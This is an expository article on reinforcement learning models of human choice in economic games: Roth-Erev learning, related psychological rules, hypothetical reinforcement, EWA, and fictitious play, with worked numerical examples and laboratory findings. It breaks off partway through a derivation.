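# Reinforcement learning models in economics: Roth-Erev learning, hypothetical reinforcement and replicator dynamics

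## What do these models try to explain?

Reinforcement learning models in economics are mathematical rules for how people change their choices when they face the same decision many times. Economists use them mostly to study games, in which each person's earnings depend on other people's choices as well as her own. The basic idea is that actions that have paid well in the past become more likely. The best known of these models, Roth-Erev learning, comes from *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), by the economist Alvin Roth and the psychologist Ido Erev. It reinforces only the action a player actually took. Rules with hypothetical reinforcement also credit the actions she did not take with some or all of what they would have earned.

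Economists need such rules because laboratory subjects often play a game differently the tenth time than they did the first. Roth and Erev took this as their starting point. In some games subjects take only a few rounds to reach the outcome that game theory predicts, while in others they are still far from it when the experiment ends.

### Games in the laboratory

An experimenter chooses a stage game, which subjects play again in every round, and pays them according to how they do. In *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (2007), Erev, Roth and colleagues had pairs of subjects play one game 500 times over networked computers. Each subject chose A or B in every round, and the two choices together determined the probability that the first player would win 4 cents. The second player won 4 cents with the remaining probability. In one of the 40 games, the first player won with probability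 0.58 when both chose A, and with probability 0.94 when she chose A and her opponent chose B. Someone who won all 500 rounds would have earned $20 plus the fee for turning up. Paying subjects in chances of a fixed prize lets the experimenters work out the theoretical prediction without first estimating how much each subject dislikes risk.

These subjects faced the same anonymous opponent throughout, which is called fixed matching. Under random matching, a player meets a new opponent each round. The subjects whose behaviour Roth and Erev modelled met a different person in each of ten rounds, always in the same role, so that every round would remain a game between strangers. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, a review of the theory, explain that a player in a large anonymous population is unlikely to meet her current opponent again for a long time, or even to meet anyone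 who has played someone who played her. She therefore has no reason to give up money now to influence what others do later. This argument applies only approximately in a laboratory session, which has far fewer people than the large population the theory describes.

Experimenters also decide what players know. In the condition with the least information, a subject sees only her realised payoff, the amount she earned from the action she took. If she knows her own payoff table and sees what her opponent chose, she can work out her foregone payoff, the amount another action would have earned against that choice, even without knowing the opponent's payoffs. In one of the games that Roth and Erev studied, subjects in a "full information" condition knew that both players had the same payoff table, whereas subjects in a "partial information" condition knew only their own. Erev and colleagues' subjects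 knew all the winning probabilities. After each round they saw the opponent's action and whether they themselves had won, but not whether the opponent had won.

In some games, players cannot observe their foregone payoffs, however detailed the instructions are. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, demands a share of a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. A proposer who is refused cannot see which smaller demand the other player would have accepted. Roth and Erev required the simulated players in their models to use only what real players in the experiment could observe. They also left out beliefs about the opponent, because their data did not show what subjects believed.

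### A small game and its equilibrium

A game with two players and two actions each is enough to show how the learning rules work. Row and Column move at the same time, with Row choosing U or D and Column choosing L or R. Each cell of the payoff table lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **D** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

A best response is an action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If Column plays L, Row's best response is U, which earns Row 4 instead of the 1 from D. But if Row plays U, Column does better with R. If Column plays R, Row does better with D, and if Row plays D, Column does better with L. So in every cell, one of the players would do better by switching actions.

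Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. They then compare actions by their expected payoffs, the average each would earn over many rounds. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can raise her expected payoff by changing only her own probabilities.

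Let p be the probability that Row plays U and q the probability that Column plays L. Row's expected payoff is 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, from U and q + 2(1 − q), or 2 − q, from D. Row will mix only if the two are equal, which requires q = 1/4. Column expects 2 − p from L and 1 + p from R, and these are equal when p = 1/2. In the game's only equilibrium, Row plays U half the time and Column plays L a quarter of the time. Row then earns 1.75 a round on average and Column 1.5.

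In equilibrium, each player's mix depends on the *other* player's payoffs. If the experimenter raised Row's payoff of 4 to 10, Row would still play U half the time, but Column would change to playing L a tenth of the time. A Row player who learns from her own earnings would presumably play U more often because of the larger payoff, at least at first.

A mixed strategy can describe play even if no one randomizes. As Fudenberg and Levine point out, its probabilities can also stand for shares of a population. When players are matched at random, "L with probability 1/4" could mean that a quarter of the people in Column's role always play L and the rest always play R.

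### Why equilibrium leaves the path open

The calculation gives the equilibrium probabilities, 1/2 and 1/4, but doesn't explain how players would reach them. Rationality doesn't explain this either. Fudenberg and Levine note that even players who all know one another to be rational may hold different expectations about what the others will do, and equilibrium requires those expectations to be correct. In a mixed equilibrium, players also have no incentive to choose the equilibrium probabilities over others. When Column plays L a quarter of the time, Row earns 1.75 on average from U, from D and from any mixture of them.

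Suppose both players begin by choosing at random, half and half. U then pays Row 2.5 on average and D only 1.5, while Column earns 1.5 from either action. If Row responds to her earnings by playing U more often, say 70 per cent of the time, R becomes the better action for Column, paying 1.7 on average against 1.3 for L. Column then shifts towards R. Once Column plays L less than a quarter of the time, D pays Row more than U, and she shifts back towards D. These swings may continue for hundreds of rounds or die down quickly. The equilibrium is the same in either case, so predicting what subjects will do in round 30 of an experiment requires a theory of how they adjust.

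Real choices do wander in this way. Erev and colleagues reported how often their subjects chose A in each successive block of 100 rounds, and in two of their games the players did not seem to find the equilibrium and stay there. In the first game, the equilibrium has the first player choosing A about 51 per cent of the time. Only one pair played it, which is weak evidence, and the first player chose A in 61 per cent of the first 100 rounds, then 48, 41, 8 and finally 14 per cent. Nine pairs played the second game, where the first player's equilibrium share of A is about 83 per cent. The first players' average share rose from 60 per cent in the first block to 67 per cent in the last.

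With experience, people often play closer to equilibrium than they did in the first round, which is why Fudenberg and Levine treat equilibrium as something that learning may or may not produce. Games with a single equilibrium in mixed strategies, like the one in the table, are a demanding test of whether learning produces it. For *Predicting How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) gathered every experiment they could find with at least a hundred rounds of such a game.

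### Learning an action or learning a plan

The simplest learning models keep a score for each action in the stage game. Row has a score for U and a score for D, and her experience changes them. A person who meets the same opponent every round could instead be learning a strategy for the whole repeated game, which is a plan that names an action for every possible history of play. The number of such plans grows very fast with the number of rounds. If both players have two actions, each has 2 plans for one round, 32 for two rounds and over two million for three.

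Players can sometimes earn more by following a plan that covers several rounds. Suppose Row always plays U while Column plays L in every third round and R in the other two. Row earns 4, 1 and 1, an average of 2, and Column earns 1, 2 and 2, an average of about 1.67. Both do better than in the equilibrium of the stage game. The arrangement is fragile, because Row would earn more by switching to D when Column plays R, and Column would earn more by playing R when she is supposed to play L. It can survive only if each player expects that breaking it would reduce her later earnings. A model that scores only U and D cannot represent such a threat, or even a plan to do something every third round. This complication doesn't arise in the games of the 500-round experiment, because the players' chances of winning always add up to one. Any pattern that raises one player's chance of winning therefore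 lowers the other's by the same amount.

In the prisoner's dilemma, what subjects learn can depend heavily on whether they keep the same partner. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth added random noise to the payoffs without changing their averages, which psychologists know slows learning. Pairs who stayed together became much worse at learning to cooperate. Among subjects who kept changing opponents, the noise *increased* cooperation, because cooperation decayed more slowly. A natural reading is that slower learning had opposite effects because the fixed pairs were learning how to keep a partner cooperating, while the other subjects were learning that defecting earns more.

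### Two regularities from psychology

The models' account of adjustment comes from research on animal and human learning. In *Animal Intelligence*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) stated the law of effect: when an animal responds to a situation and satisfaction closely follows, the response becomes "more firmly connected with the situation" and more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort has a larger effect. Money payoffs in a laboratory game fit this description fairly well, since they vary in size and arrive straight after the choice. Thorndike thought the timing was important. He expected that a cat that had to wait 500 seconds for the door to open after turning a button would almost certainly never form the habit.

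Thorndike also believed that the law of effect, together with a law of exercise under which repetition alone strengthens a response, explained all learning, including reasoning. Economists who use reinforcement models don't have to accept that claim. Consider a subject who earns 1 from L, notices that R would have paid 2, and switches. She has learned from a response she never made, which the law of effect as Thorndike stated it does not cover. Hypothetical reinforcement extends the models to such cases.

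The second regularity is the power law of practice, which Roth and Erev trace back at least to work by Blackburn in 1936. People improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The law is usually written T = aP^(−b), where T is the time a person needs for a task on the Pth attempt, and a and b are positive constants. If a is 100 seconds and b is 0.3, the first attempt takes 100 seconds, the tenth about 50 and the hundredth about 25. The economists borrow only the shape of the curve, steep early and flat later, because choosing between U and D is different from getting faster at a task.

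### From Thorndike to Roth and Erev

Psychologists expressed the law of effect mathematically in the early 1950s. Suppes, in *Estes Statistical Learning Theory*, dates the start of this era to a 1950 paper by William Estes, soon followed by the work of Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, applied their equations to rats in a maze, dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, and people choosing between two options. Models of this family change choice probabilities directly. In a simple version, a reward moves the probability of the rewarded action a fixed fraction of the way towards one. If the fraction is one tenth, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.55, whether in round 2 or round 200. Such a model follows the law of effect, but its learning curve need not flatten with experience.

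In early work on games, Atkinson and Suppes extended a linear model of this kind from one learner to two, and Suppes and Carlsmith (1962), in *Experimental Analysis of a Duopoly Situation*, applied a related theory to an experiment on a market with two sellers. The models had become popular because psychologists' experiments had contradicted the equilibrium predictions for simple games. According to Erev and colleagues, interest faded after larger and more varied datasets contradicted the learning models too.

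John Cross (1973) applied stochastic learning theory to firms and markets in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*. In 1981 Harley proposed the rule that later became the basic Roth-Erev model. Harley intended it as an approximation to evolutionary dynamics, a field that also includes the replicator dynamics, in which successful strategies spread through a population. In *On Designing Economic Agents That Behave Like Human Agents*, Brian Arthur (1993) fitted a closely related rule to human choices from psychological experiments, so that economists could replace perfectly rational agents with realistic learners. Arthur kept the learning rate constant by rescaling the scores after each choice.

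Roth and Erev let the scores accumulate instead. Each new payoff is a smaller part of a growing total, so the learning curve flattens as the power law requires. They gave every player in a game this rule, simulated their play against one another, and compared the results with the choices of laboratory subjects, some of whom took part in a bargaining and market experiment run in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States.

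## How does Roth-Erev learning work?

In the basic model of Roth and Erev, a player has a positive number for each of her actions, called its propensity, and actions with larger propensities are more likely. Before the first round, each action k has an initial propensity q_k(1). In round t she chooses action k with a probability equal to its propensity divided by the sum of all her propensities, which is the ratio choice rule:

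p_k(t) = q_k(t) / Σ q_j(t)

If she plays action k and earns x, she adds x to the propensity of k and leaves the others alone:

q_k(t + 1) = q_k(t) + x

Suppose in the game with actions U and D, both of Row's propensities start at 5, so she plays each action half the time. In the first round she plays U, Column plays L, and Row earns 4. Her propensities are now 9 and 5, and the probability of U rises to 9/14, or about 0.64. If she had played D against L, she would have earned 1, making her propensities 5 and 6, and the probability of U would have fallen to 5/11, or about 0.45.

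The fall is odd, because U would have earned 4 against L, which was a reason to play U more. But the rule uses only the realised payoff, and D earned something. In the basic model, any positive payoff makes an action more likely, even if another action would have earned more. A payoff of zero changes nothing, so an action becomes less likely only when another action earns a positive payoff.

Bereby-Meyer and Erev (1998), in *On Learning To Become a Successful Loser*, trace the ratio choice rule to psychology experiments in which Herrnstein let pigeons choose between two alternatives. In one kind of task, the birds divided their choices in proportion to the total reinforcement they had collected from each alternative. Because the rule uses totals, an action can build up a high propensity just by being played often. If Row has earned 1 from D ten times and 4 from U twice, D has gained 10 and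 U only 8, although U's payoff was four times as large.

Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, note that statisticians have proposed the same procedure for clinical trials. An urn holds balls in a different colour for each treatment. For each new patient, the doctors draw a ball, give the treatment of that colour and put the ball back. If the treatment succeeds, they add another ball of the same colour. The number of balls of a colour corresponds to a propensity, and the added ball to a payoff. Economists often call the rule the Erev-Roth model. *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the rule in linguistics, calls it Harley-Roth-Erev because Harley proposed it first.

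### Why learning slows down

One more ball makes a difference in an urn of ten and very little in an urn of a thousand. Roth-Erev learning slows in the same way, and a short calculation shows how quickly. Let Q be the sum of a player's propensities and p the probability of the action she plays. A payoff of x raises that probability from q/Q to (q + x)/(Q + x), which is an increase of

x(1 − p) / (Q + x)

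In Row's first round, Q was 10, and a payoff of 4 raised the probability of U by 0.14. If she earns 1.75 a round on average, Q reaches 185 after 100 rounds. The same payoff then raises a probability of 0.5 by only about 0.01, and after 500 rounds by about 0.002. The step size, meaning how much one round's payoff changes choice probabilities, is therefore roughly proportional to 1/Q.

The ratio of the initial propensities determines how likely the player is to choose each action in the first round. Their sum, which Roth and Erev call the strength S(1), determines how fast she learns at the start. With S(1) = 100 instead of 10, Row's first payoff of 4 would have raised the probability of U by only 0.02. Roth and Erev reported simulations with S(1) = 10, about the size of the payoffs in their games. When they tried 100, learning was somewhat slower at first, but they noticed no other difference.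 If a modeller assumes that all actions start out equally likely, S(1) is the model's only parameter.

### What the player has to know

To follow the basic rule, Row needs to know which actions she has and what she has just earned. She doesn't need to see Column's choice, know either payoff table, or even realise that she has an opponent, so Hopkins and Posch treat a one-person decision as a one-player game. The rule also ignores Row's forgone payoffs, even when she could easily work them out.

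The rule therefore predicts the same learning whether or not subjects know their opponents' payoffs, provided they start with the same propensities. In one of Roth and Erev's three games, two players contribute in turn to a common project, but only the larger contribution counts. The first player does best by contributing nothing and leaving the second to contribute. Every first player learned to do this before the tenth round when subjects knew both players' payoffs, but some did not when subjects knew only their own. Play moved towards the same outcome in both conditions, but the extra information, which the rule does not use, sped it up.

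### The rules of Cross and Arthur

To use Cross's version of the Bush-Mosteller model, which has no propensities, the modeller first scales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. If an action with probability p earns the scaled payoff u, its new probability is

p' = p + u(1 − p)

and each other action's probability falls by the fraction u. Börgers and Sarin, in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, studied a version of this theory in games. A more general form, as in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), multiplies u by a step size α, so that the modeller can slow learning down.

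If we divide Row's payoffs by ten, a payoff of 4 becomes 0.4, and playing U against L raises the probability of U from 0.5 to 0.7. The Roth-Erev update has the same form, with x/(Q + x) in place of u. This fraction shrinks as Q grows, so the player becomes less responsive to a payoff of a given size, which never happens in Cross's model.

A rule that keeps responding strongly can settle on the wrong action. Suppose a player using Cross's rule chooses between U, which always pays 1, and D, which always pays 0.5, starting with equal probabilities. Each time she plays D, the probability of U halves, so it falls to 0.25 after one round of D and 0.125 after two. The chance that she never tries U is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × ..., or about 0.29. A smaller step size makes this outcome less likely but does not rule it out. A Roth-Erev player who starts with a propensity of 5 for each action would still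 play U with probability 1/12 after a hundred rounds of D. Her probability of playing U falls so slowly that she is certain to try it eventually.

In the form of Arthur's rule that Hopkins and Posch analyse, the player adds her payoff to a propensity as before, then multiplies all her propensities by the same number so that they sum to C times the number of the next round, where C is a positive constant. This doesn't change the current probabilities, because the ratios between propensities stay the same. But it fixes the step size in round n at 1/(nC), whereas in the Roth-Erev model the step size depends on how much the player has earned.

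Under Arthur's rule, a player can get stuck on the worse action if C is too small. Hopkins and Posch consider a game in which each player always earns 2 from one action and 1 from the other. If C is less than 1, there is a positive probability that a player ends up playing the worse action for ever. During a long run of the worse action, the probability of the better one shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/C), which is fast enough for the player to abandon it when C is below 1. In games with two players and two actions each, a C larger than every payoff prevents this. Hopkins and Posch proved that the basic Roth-Erev rule settles on the worse action in such a game with probability zero.

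### Cutoff, experimentation and forgetting

Roth and Erev also simulated three modifications of their basic model. The first is a cutoff, under which a player permanently drops any action whose probability falls below 0.01. Without a cutoff, a simulated player may take an action that she had one chance in ten thousand of taking, and the rest of the simulation may depend on it. Roth and Erev did not want predictions to depend on events too rare for an experiment to reveal. The cutoff also lets play settle down in a finite time, but it brings back the danger of settling on a bad action. A player who has a lucky run with an inferior action may drop the better ones before giving them a fair trial.

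The second modification, local experimentation, keeps players trying actions similar to a successful one. Psychologists had found that rewarding an animal for one response also strengthens similar responses, an effect they call generalisation. Roth and Erev therefore split a fraction ε of each payoff between the actions adjacent to the chosen one, using values of 0.05 and 0.1 for ε. In their simplified ultimatum game, the proposer demands between 1 and 9 units out of 10, and the responder sets the largest demand she will accept. Suppose the proposer demands 7 and the responder would have accepted 8. With ε = 0.05, the proposer adds 6.65 to the propensity for demanding 7 and 0.175 to each of the propensities for 6 and 8. The responder earns 3, so she adds 2.85 to the propensity for her limit of 8 and 0.075 to each of the propensities for 7 and 9.

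A demand of 9 has only one neighbour, and Roth and Erev let it keep the share that a higher neighbour would have received. This pushes demands slightly upwards, towards the equilibrium demand of 9. They preferred this to a downward push, which could have looked like the reason their simulated proposers failed to reach 9. Local experimentation also prevents a player from settling completely on one action. If she plays an action almost all the time, its two neighbours each keep a probability close to ε/2.

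The third modification is gradual forgetting. After each round, the player multiplies all her propensities by 1 − φ, where φ is a small number such as 0.001. Without forgetting, the sum of the propensities grows without limit and learning almost stops. With φ = 0.001, the sum levels off at about a thousand times the player's average payoff, where she forgets as much in each round as she gains. Forgetting at this rate has almost no effect on a ten-round experiment. Roth and Erev included it to see how their models would differ in the very long run.

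### Payoffs below zero

Every version so far can produce negative probabilities if a player can lose money. If Row's propensities are 5 and 5 and she loses 6 by playing U, the propensity of U becomes −1 and the ratio rule gives it a probability of −1/4. In the three-parameter version, which Erev and Roth used in 1998, the reinforcement is x − x_min, the payoff minus the lowest possible payoff, so it is never negative. With two actions, the player first multiplies both propensities by 1 − φ. She then adds a share 1 − ε of the reinforcement to the propensity of the action she played and a share ε to the propensity of the other.

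The values ε = 0.2, φ = 0.1 and S(1) = 9 best fitted their data, with S(1) now measured in units of the average reinforcement from choosing at random. Row's worst payoff is 1, so her payoffs of 4, 1, 1 and 2 become reinforcements of 3, 0, 0 and 1, which average 1. Each propensity therefore starts at 4.5, and forgetting reduces it to 4.05 in the first round. If she plays U against L, she adds 2.4 to U and 0.6 to D, and the probability of U rises to 0.58. If she plays D against L, she adds nothing to either propensity and the probability of U stays at one half, whereas the basic rule would have reinforced D.

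The 0.6 that D receives is a share of what U earned and does not depend on what D would have earned, so this is not hypothetical reinforcement. The player needs slightly more information than in the basic model, because she must know her worst and average payoffs or learn them in the first few rounds. She also keeps learning at a nearly constant rate. The sum of her propensities starts at nine times the average reinforcement and, with φ = 0.1, levels off at about ten times the average reinforcement, so the step size hardly shrinks unless she starts earning more.

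Experimenters can test the effect of subtracting the worst payoff by adding 10 to all of Row's payoffs, which leaves her incentives and the equilibrium unchanged. In the three-parameter version her behaviour doesn't change either, because the worst payoff also rises by 10. In the basic model her behaviour changes a great deal. Starting from propensities of 5 and 5, playing U against L now raises the probability of U to 0.79, and playing D against L lowers it to 0.24, so Row's early choices depend largely on luck. Later, the sum of her propensities grows by more than 10 a round, so the small difference between what U and D pay has little effect.

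Multiplying all payoffs by ten doesn't change the predicted behaviour if the modeller also multiplies the initial propensities by ten, because every ratio stays the same. This is why it helps to measure S(1) in units of the average payoff. The prediction is roughly right. Bereby-Meyer and Erev cite an experiment by Myers and colleagues in which multiplying payoffs by ten had only a small effect on the speed of learning.

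In another solution to the problem of losses, the player compares each payoff with a reference point that moves with her experience. Bereby-Meyer and Erev illustrate the idea with an experiment that Tinklepaugh published in 1928. Monkeys learned a task quickly whether the reward was banana or lettuce, but an animal used to banana got worse at the task when it found lettuce instead. In Erev and Roth's adjustable reference point model, the reinforcement from a payoff x is x − ρ(t), where the reference point ρ(t) starts at zero. After each round, the reference point moves towards the latest payoff, by 1 per cent of the gap if the payoff was at or above the reference point and by 2 per cent if it was below. Payoffs below the reference point reduce the propensity of the chosen action, but never below 0.0001.

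### Does adding a constant change how people learn?

Bereby-Meyer and Erev had 42 students at the Technion in Israel each guess 500 times which of two colours would appear next. One colour appeared 70 per cent of the time, so the best policy was always to guess that colour. Fourteen students earned 4 points for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. Another fourteen gained 2 for a right guess and lost 2 for a wrong one, and the rest earned nothing for a right guess and lost 4 for a wrong one. The three groups began with 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 points respectively, so that the same guesses led to the same final earnings on average.

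The adjustable reference point model predicts the slowest learning in the first group. While the reference point is near zero, a student who can only gain adds an average of 2.8 points to the propensity of the common colour each time she guesses it, but she also adds an average of 1.2 to the propensity of the rare colour each time she guesses that one. A student who gains or loses 2 points adds an average of 0.8 to the propensity of the common colour when she guesses it, and subtracts an average of 0.8 from the propensity of the rare colour when she guesses that one.

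The students behaved as the model predicted. Those who could only gain chose the common colour significantly less often than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for the overall effect), and the two groups that could lose did not differ significantly. With parameter values from earlier studies, the model's typical error was about 4 percentage points in the share of best choices in each block of 100 rounds. The three-parameter version, which predicts no difference between the groups, was off by about 16 points. Bereby-Meyer and Erev then fitted the parameters of six rival models to these data, but none did as well as the adjustable reference point model had done with the values from earlier studies.

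The effect might have existed only when people make decisions alone. Rapoport and Boebel had found no significant effect of adding a constant in a game with five actions each, though their subjects played only 120 rounds. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, had 56 students play a game with two actions each for 500 rounds in fixed pairs. Half won 1 point or nothing, and the others won or lost half a point. Players who could lose chose the action that had paid better on average so far in 67.9 per cent of rounds, against 63.2 per cent for the others. Erev and colleagues called the difference significant at the 5 per cent level. Their test statistic (t = 2.0 with 26 degrees of freedom) falls just short of that level in a two-sided test, so the evidence from games is weaker than the evidence from guessing colours.

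They also noticed that the model could not be right for large constants. If a right guess paid 104 and a wrong one 100, the reference point would need more than a hundred rounds to catch up, and until then the player would strongly reinforce whatever she did. The model predicts that she would still be choosing almost at random after 500 rounds, even if the same colour appeared every time.

A milder version of this test contradicted the model. Twenty-eight Technion students repeated the guessing task. Some earned 6 points for a right guess and 2 for a wrong one, while the others lost 2 or 6. The model predicted a large difference between the groups, but there was almost none. Both groups learned about as slowly as the students who had earned 4 or nothing, and significantly more slowly than the students who had gained or lost 2 and those who had lost nothing or 4. So a 2-point shift that introduced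 losses affected learning more than an 8-point shift from all losses to all gains.

One possible explanation was that people use zero as their reference point only if zero is among the payoffs they might receive. To test this, Erev and colleagues added 50 rounds that paid zero whatever the subject did, and again found no difference between gains and losses. They also found no difference when they told subjects only to choose between two keys and showed them only their payoffs, which is all the information the model uses. Each condition of these two experiments had only nine students, too few to rule out a small effect, but the model had predicted a large one.

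Erev and colleagues proposed two ways to fix the model. In the first, the player forgets faster and moves her reference point faster when her recent reinforcements are large relative to how much they vary. In the second, there is no reference point, and the player keeps an average payoff for each action instead of a total. She also sometimes follows a third strategy, choosing whichever action has led to losses less often. When a right guess pays nothing and a wrong one costs 4, this strategy favours the common colour, which avoids a loss 70 per cent of the time. When the payoffs are −2 and −6, every guess is a loss and the strategy doesn't help, which would explain why those students learned slowly.

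They devised both repairs after seeing the results, so fitting the guessing tasks was a weak test. Across all nine conditions, the typical error was about 3.5 percentage points for the model with averages and about 4 for the best model with a reference point. Erev and colleagues then used the same parameter values to predict behaviour in the 12 games from the 1998 study. There the model with a reference point did better, with an error of a little over 8 points, compared with almost 10 for the model with averages.

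## What changes when players also learn from choices they did not make?

The basic Roth-Erev rule ignores foregone payoffs, which are what a player's other actions would have earned against the opponent's actual choice. Hypothetical reinforcement adds some or all of each foregone payoff to the score of the action that would have earned it. The full version adds all of it, so when Column plays L, Row adds 4 to her score for U and 1 to her score for D, whichever she played.

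Models of this kind usually turn scores into choices with the logit choice rule. If A_k is the score of action k, the player chooses it with probability

p_k = exp(βA_k) / Σ exp(βA_j)

The parameter β measures how sensitive Row is to differences in the scores. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the action with the highest score. Suppose β = 0.1 and Row's scores start equal. After Column plays L, U is 3 points ahead and its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or 0.574. If Column plays R instead, D is 1 point ahead and the probability of U is 0.475. These probabilities are the same whichever action Row played. Under Roth-Erev learning, by contrast, Column's choice of L makes U more likely only if Row played U.

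The logit rule depends on the differences between scores, whereas the ratio rule depends on their ratios. When U gains 3 points on D, the odds of U rise by a factor of e^0.3, about 1.35, whether this happens in round 2 or round 200. A probability of 0.5 always moves to 0.574, so learning doesn't slow down as the scores accumulate. The logit rule also works with negative scores, because an exponential is always positive. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, describe this combination of cumulative payoffs and exponential choice as a widely studied rule that leads to the replicator dynamics.

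Hypothetical reinforcement requires a player to know her foregone payoffs. She can work them out from her own payoff table and the opponent's last action, or someone can tell her what each action would have earned. Sometimes she can infer the opponent's action from her own payoff. Row earns either 4 or 1 from U and either 1 or 2 from D, so if she knows her table, the payoff from her chosen action always reveals what Column did.

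Knowing foregone payoffs matters a great deal when most players earn nothing. In a beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fraction of the average, such as 70 per cent, wins a prize. In equilibrium, everyone chooses zero. The losers earn nothing, so the basic Roth-Erev rule leaves their propensities unchanged, although they can work out which numbers would have won. *Behavioural Game Theory*, by Camerer, Ho and Chong, analyses experiments in which subjects began around the middle of the range, and by the fifth round half of them chose numbers from 1 to 10. A model that reinforced only realised payoffs learned far too slowly to match the subjects' behaviour.

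### The EWA model

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, let the weight on foregone payoffs take any value between zero and one. In their model, experience-weighted attraction (EWA), each action has an attraction A_k(t), and the player also has an experience weight N(t), which measures how much past experience her attractions represent. After round t, both change:

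N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1

A_k(t) = [φN(t − 1)A_k(t − 1) + w_k(t)π_k(t)] / N(t)

Here π_k(t) is what action k earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's choice in round t. The weight w_k(t) is 1 for the action the player took and δ for every other action. The player then chooses her next action using the logit rule.

The parameter δ is the weight on forgone payoffs relative to realised ones. Camerer and colleagues suggest that δ reflects how readily people imagine what they could have earned, how much they regret missing it, and how reliable their information about forgone payoffs is.

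The parameter φ is the share of each attraction that carries over to the next round. In the Roth-Erev model, φ was the share lost, so φ = 0.1 there corresponds to φ = 0.9 here. A low φ can mean that people forget, or that they deliberately discard old evidence because they think the other players are changing.

The parameter ρ does the same for the experience weight, and it mainly affects how large attractions can grow. Suppose φ = 0.9, and in every round U receives a credit of 2.5 and D a credit of 1.5. If ρ is also 0.9, the attractions are averages and level off at 2.5 and 1.5. If ρ is zero, they are running totals and level off at 25 and 15. With β = 0.1, the player ends up choosing U with probability 0.525 in the first case and 0.731 in the second.

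The starting value N(0) is the number of rounds of experience that the initial attractions are worth. If ρ and φ are both 1, the first payoff has a weight of one half in the new attraction when N(0) = 1 and one tenth when N(0) = 9.

### How much must a foregone payoff count?

Suppose attractions are running totals and Row plays D against L. The attraction of U rises by 4δ and that of D by 1. If the two were equal before, her choice shifts towards U when δ is above 1/4 and towards D when it is below. In general, a player moves away from the action she just took if δ times the best foregone payoff exceeds the realised payoff. The table shows the probability of U after one round, with β = 0.1 and equal starting attractions.

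| Row and Column play | U gains | D gains | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, L | 4 | δ | 0.599 | 0.587 | 0.574 |
| D, L | 4δ | 1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.574 |
| U, R | 1 | 2δ | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| D, R | δ | 2 | 0.450 | 0.463 | 0.475 |

With δ = 0, Row becomes more likely to repeat whatever she did, while with δ = 1, what she learns depends only on Column's choice. At δ = 0.5, Row learns from her mistake when she plays D against L, where the better action would have paid four times as much. Her behavior doesn't change when she plays U against R, where the better action would have paid only twice as much.

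The threshold of 1/4 depends on which payoff counts as zero. If the experimenter adds 10 to all of Row's payoffs, U gains 14δ and D gains 11, so Row shifts towards U only if δ exceeds 0.79. Camerer and colleagues subtract the lowest possible payoff before they apply the model, as Erev and Roth did. D then gains nothing against L, so any positive δ moves Row towards U. An estimate of δ therefore means little unless we know how the modeller scaled the payoffs. When δ = 1, the choice of zero doesn't matter, because adding a constant raises every attraction equally and leaves the logit choice probabilities unchanged.

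### Learning about the opponent

Another family of models starts from beliefs. In fictitious play, a player counts how often her opponent has chosen each action, beginning from some initial counts. She takes the probability of each action to be its share of the total count, and chooses a best response to these beliefs. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a Bayesian would reason this way if she thought the opponent drew every action from the same unknown probabilities. This assumption is usually false, since the opponent is learning too, but they consider it a reasonable first hypothesis. In weighted fictitious play, the player multiplies the old counts by φ before adding the new observation, so recent choices matter more.

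Players who use fictitious play can do very badly. In an example that Fudenberg and Levine take from Fudenberg and Kreps, two players each earn 1 if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. Each starts with a count of 1 for the other player choosing A and about 1.41 for B. Both expect B, so both play A. The count for A rises to 2, so both now expect A and play B. They keep switching actions at the same time and never earn anything. Each plays A half the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, and their beliefs about each other approach the same even split.

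In stochastic fictitious play, the player forms the same beliefs but is only more likely, not certain, to choose better responses, for example by applying the logit rule to her expected payoffs. The randomness may come from small private shocks that change what each action is worth to her from round to round. A slight change in beliefs then no longer flips her from one action to another, and actual choice probabilities can settle at a mixed equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine add that, in the long run, her average payoff is at least about as good as that of the best single action against the opponent's observed frequencies. The players who alternate in step fail this test, because either action, played every round, would have earned half a point a round against the other player's choices.

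### Acting as if one had beliefs

Camerer and Ho showed that reinforcement and belief learning can produce exactly the same choices, although they seem to be different psychological processes. A reinforcement learner remembers the payoffs of actions, while a belief learner remembers what her opponent did. When δ = 1 and ρ = φ, the attractions in experience-weighted attraction (EWA) learning equal the expected payoffs of a player who uses weighted fictitious play.

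To see why, let n_L(t) and n_R(t) be Row's counts of Column's actions after round t, and let N(t) be their sum. Row multiplies both counts by φ and adds 1 to one of them, so

N(t) = φN(t − 1) + 1

This is the EWA equation for the experience weight when ρ = φ. Now write π(k, L) for what action k pays against L. Row's expected payoff from action k is

E_k(t) = [n_L(t)π(k, L) + n_R(t)π(k, R)] / N(t)

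Suppose Column plays L in round t. The new counts are n_L(t) = φn_L(t − 1) + 1 and n_R(t) = φn_R(t − 1). Substituting them gives

E_k(t) = [φ(n_L(t − 1)π(k, L) + n_R(t − 1)π(k, R)) + π(k, L)] / N(t)

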